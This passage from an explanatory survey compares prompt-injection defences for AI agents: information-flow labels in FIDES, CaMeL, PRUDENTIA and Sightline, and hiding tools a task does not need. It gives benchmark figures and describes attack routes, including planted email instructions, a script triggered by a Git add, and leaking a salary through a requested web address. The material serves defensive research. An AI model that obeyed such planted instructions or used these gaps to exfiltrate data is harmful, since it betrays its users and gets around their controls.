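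The absence of successful attacks depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data, such as the body of an email, as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to decide, before seeing any attacks, which of its data outsiders could tamper with.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, takes a similar approach. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) welcomed it after more than two years of little progress on the problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how one model sees the user's request and writes a plan, while another handles untrusted content. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may use it, and a program checks each tool call against a policy for that tool. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri,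 Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES is more flexible, since its planning model can choose to read the hidden text, after which tighter limits apply.

Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67%, but later tests found it less useful. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. The paper's own system completed 59 but let a few attacks through. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may explain part of the drop from 67%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also found that, with its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became much less useful.

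AgentDojo may be too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026) used more changeable tasks to test GPT-4o agents with several defences, most of which had performed well on AgentDojo. The defended agents completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent did.

### Successors in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues argue that an unprotected agent is the wrong comparison, because products such as GitHub Copilot already require the user to approve any consequential action. Using the o3-mini model, they measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without any approvals. An agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%. PRUDENTIA is built on FIDES but also gives the planning model the applicable rules, so the model can plan around them. Measured this way, the labels make an agent more useful, because it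 can act without approval whenever the rules show that an action is safe.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With the o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). However, a user who endorses an email containing malicious instructions approves them all at once.

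Labels can also spread too far. If an agent reads ten documents and uses one, the cautious choice is to give its answer the labels of all ten, which may block a harmless action. *Sightline* (November 2026) estimates which inputs affected a result and keeps only their labels. Under a rule like the one in FIDES, its method blocked all 34 attack calls.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. Their version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Because the planning model can't see the screen, it has to write a branch in advance for everything that might appear, such as a cookie pop-up. An attacker can't add a step to this plan, but a misleading image on the screen can still send the agent down the wrong branch.

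### Rules for the last step instead of the whole chain

In ChainFuzzer's example of a software patch, a web search can lead to the agent running a stranger's file. With these labels, a reviewer doesn't have to work out in advance how that could happen. The reviewer can write one rule, that the tool for running files must reject any file labeled untrusted. The rule covers every chain that ends at that tool, however long, provided the file keeps its label when the agent saves it.

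Somebody still has to recognise the last step of a combination as dangerous. In Cyata's attack on the Git and file-system servers, the script ran when the agent added a file to a repository, which few people would have thought to restrict. A broader rule against writing files after reading untrusted text would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked a good deal of ordinary programming.

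The labels also take work. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft also offers a gateway that adds labels to other companies' MCP servers. For each tool, a developer has to specify the output format, write a function that labels the output, and write or choose a policy, which makes 150 items for 50 tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL also needs output formats in advance, and treats writing them as a modest, one-time task for developers.

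Some labels are guesses. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label everything from public repositories as public and untrusted, and everything from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both can't post publicly, which would have stopped the theft that Invariant Labs demonstrated. The restriction resembles Meta's Rule of Two, but it depends on what the agent has actually read. But a private repository can also contain an outsider's text, such as a supplier's documentation, which would be wrongly labeled as trusted.

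Information can also leak through an agent's choices, for example if an observer can see which tools it calls. FIDES isn't designed to prevent this. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which proposes a rival system, found that FIDES missed 23 of 40 indirect flows of this general kind and wrongly flagged 94 of 140 harmless cases.

### Hiding tools until a task needs them

A developer can also reduce the number of possible combinations by withholding most tools from the agent. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes a program that decides at each step which tools the model can see. Each tool has a record of the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it requires. The program finds a sequence of tools that leads from the current facts to the user's goal, and shows the model only the next tools in that sequence. It hides a risky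 tool until a trusted step has supplied the required authorisation.

If the user asks for a summary of an email, the agent never gets the tool for sending email, so an instruction planted in the email can't make the agent use it. If the user asks for a reply, the agent gets the tool once a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

The program scores each route by adding the number of steps to λ times the total risk, then picks the route with the lowest score. Reading has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1, and an action such as sending or deleting 4. A one-step route with a risk of 4 scores 1 + 4λ and a six-step route with no risk scores 6, so the program picks the longer route when λ is above 1.25. In tests with λ at 0.5, the program chose shortcuts that it then blocked, and the agent failed half of the tasks that needed authorisation. With λ at 2, the agent completed all of them.

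Iyer and Babu ran 240 attacks on each of seven models. When the program chose a model's tools only by whether they led towards the goal, the models made the attacker's high-risk call 25% of the time. When it also considered risk and authorisation, they never did. Both rates were the same for every model, which isn't very surprising, because a model can't call a tool it doesn't have and the 25% matches the share of test tasks that Iyer and Babu had written with a risky shortcut. In a further test with a simple simulated agent, they let the planted text forge the authorisation, and the rate went back to 25%.

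If a task needs only five of an agent's 50 tools, limiting the agent to those five cuts the number of three-tool combinations from 19,600 to 10. The reduction is smaller in a long session, because text the agent has read stays in its context after the tool that read it is removed. A developer would have to consider every tool the agent has had since the session began.

Someone also has to predict which tools are risky. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk levels apply to one tool at a time and so miss tools that are dangerous only in combination. A file reader and a web client that only fetches pages would both count as low-risk, so neither would need authorisation. If a user asks how the company's salaries compare with published ones, the agent needs both tools, and an attacker could plant an instruction on one of the web pages to put a salary in the next web address the agent requests.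 Hiding tools wouldn't help here, but a label on the salary file could still block the request.
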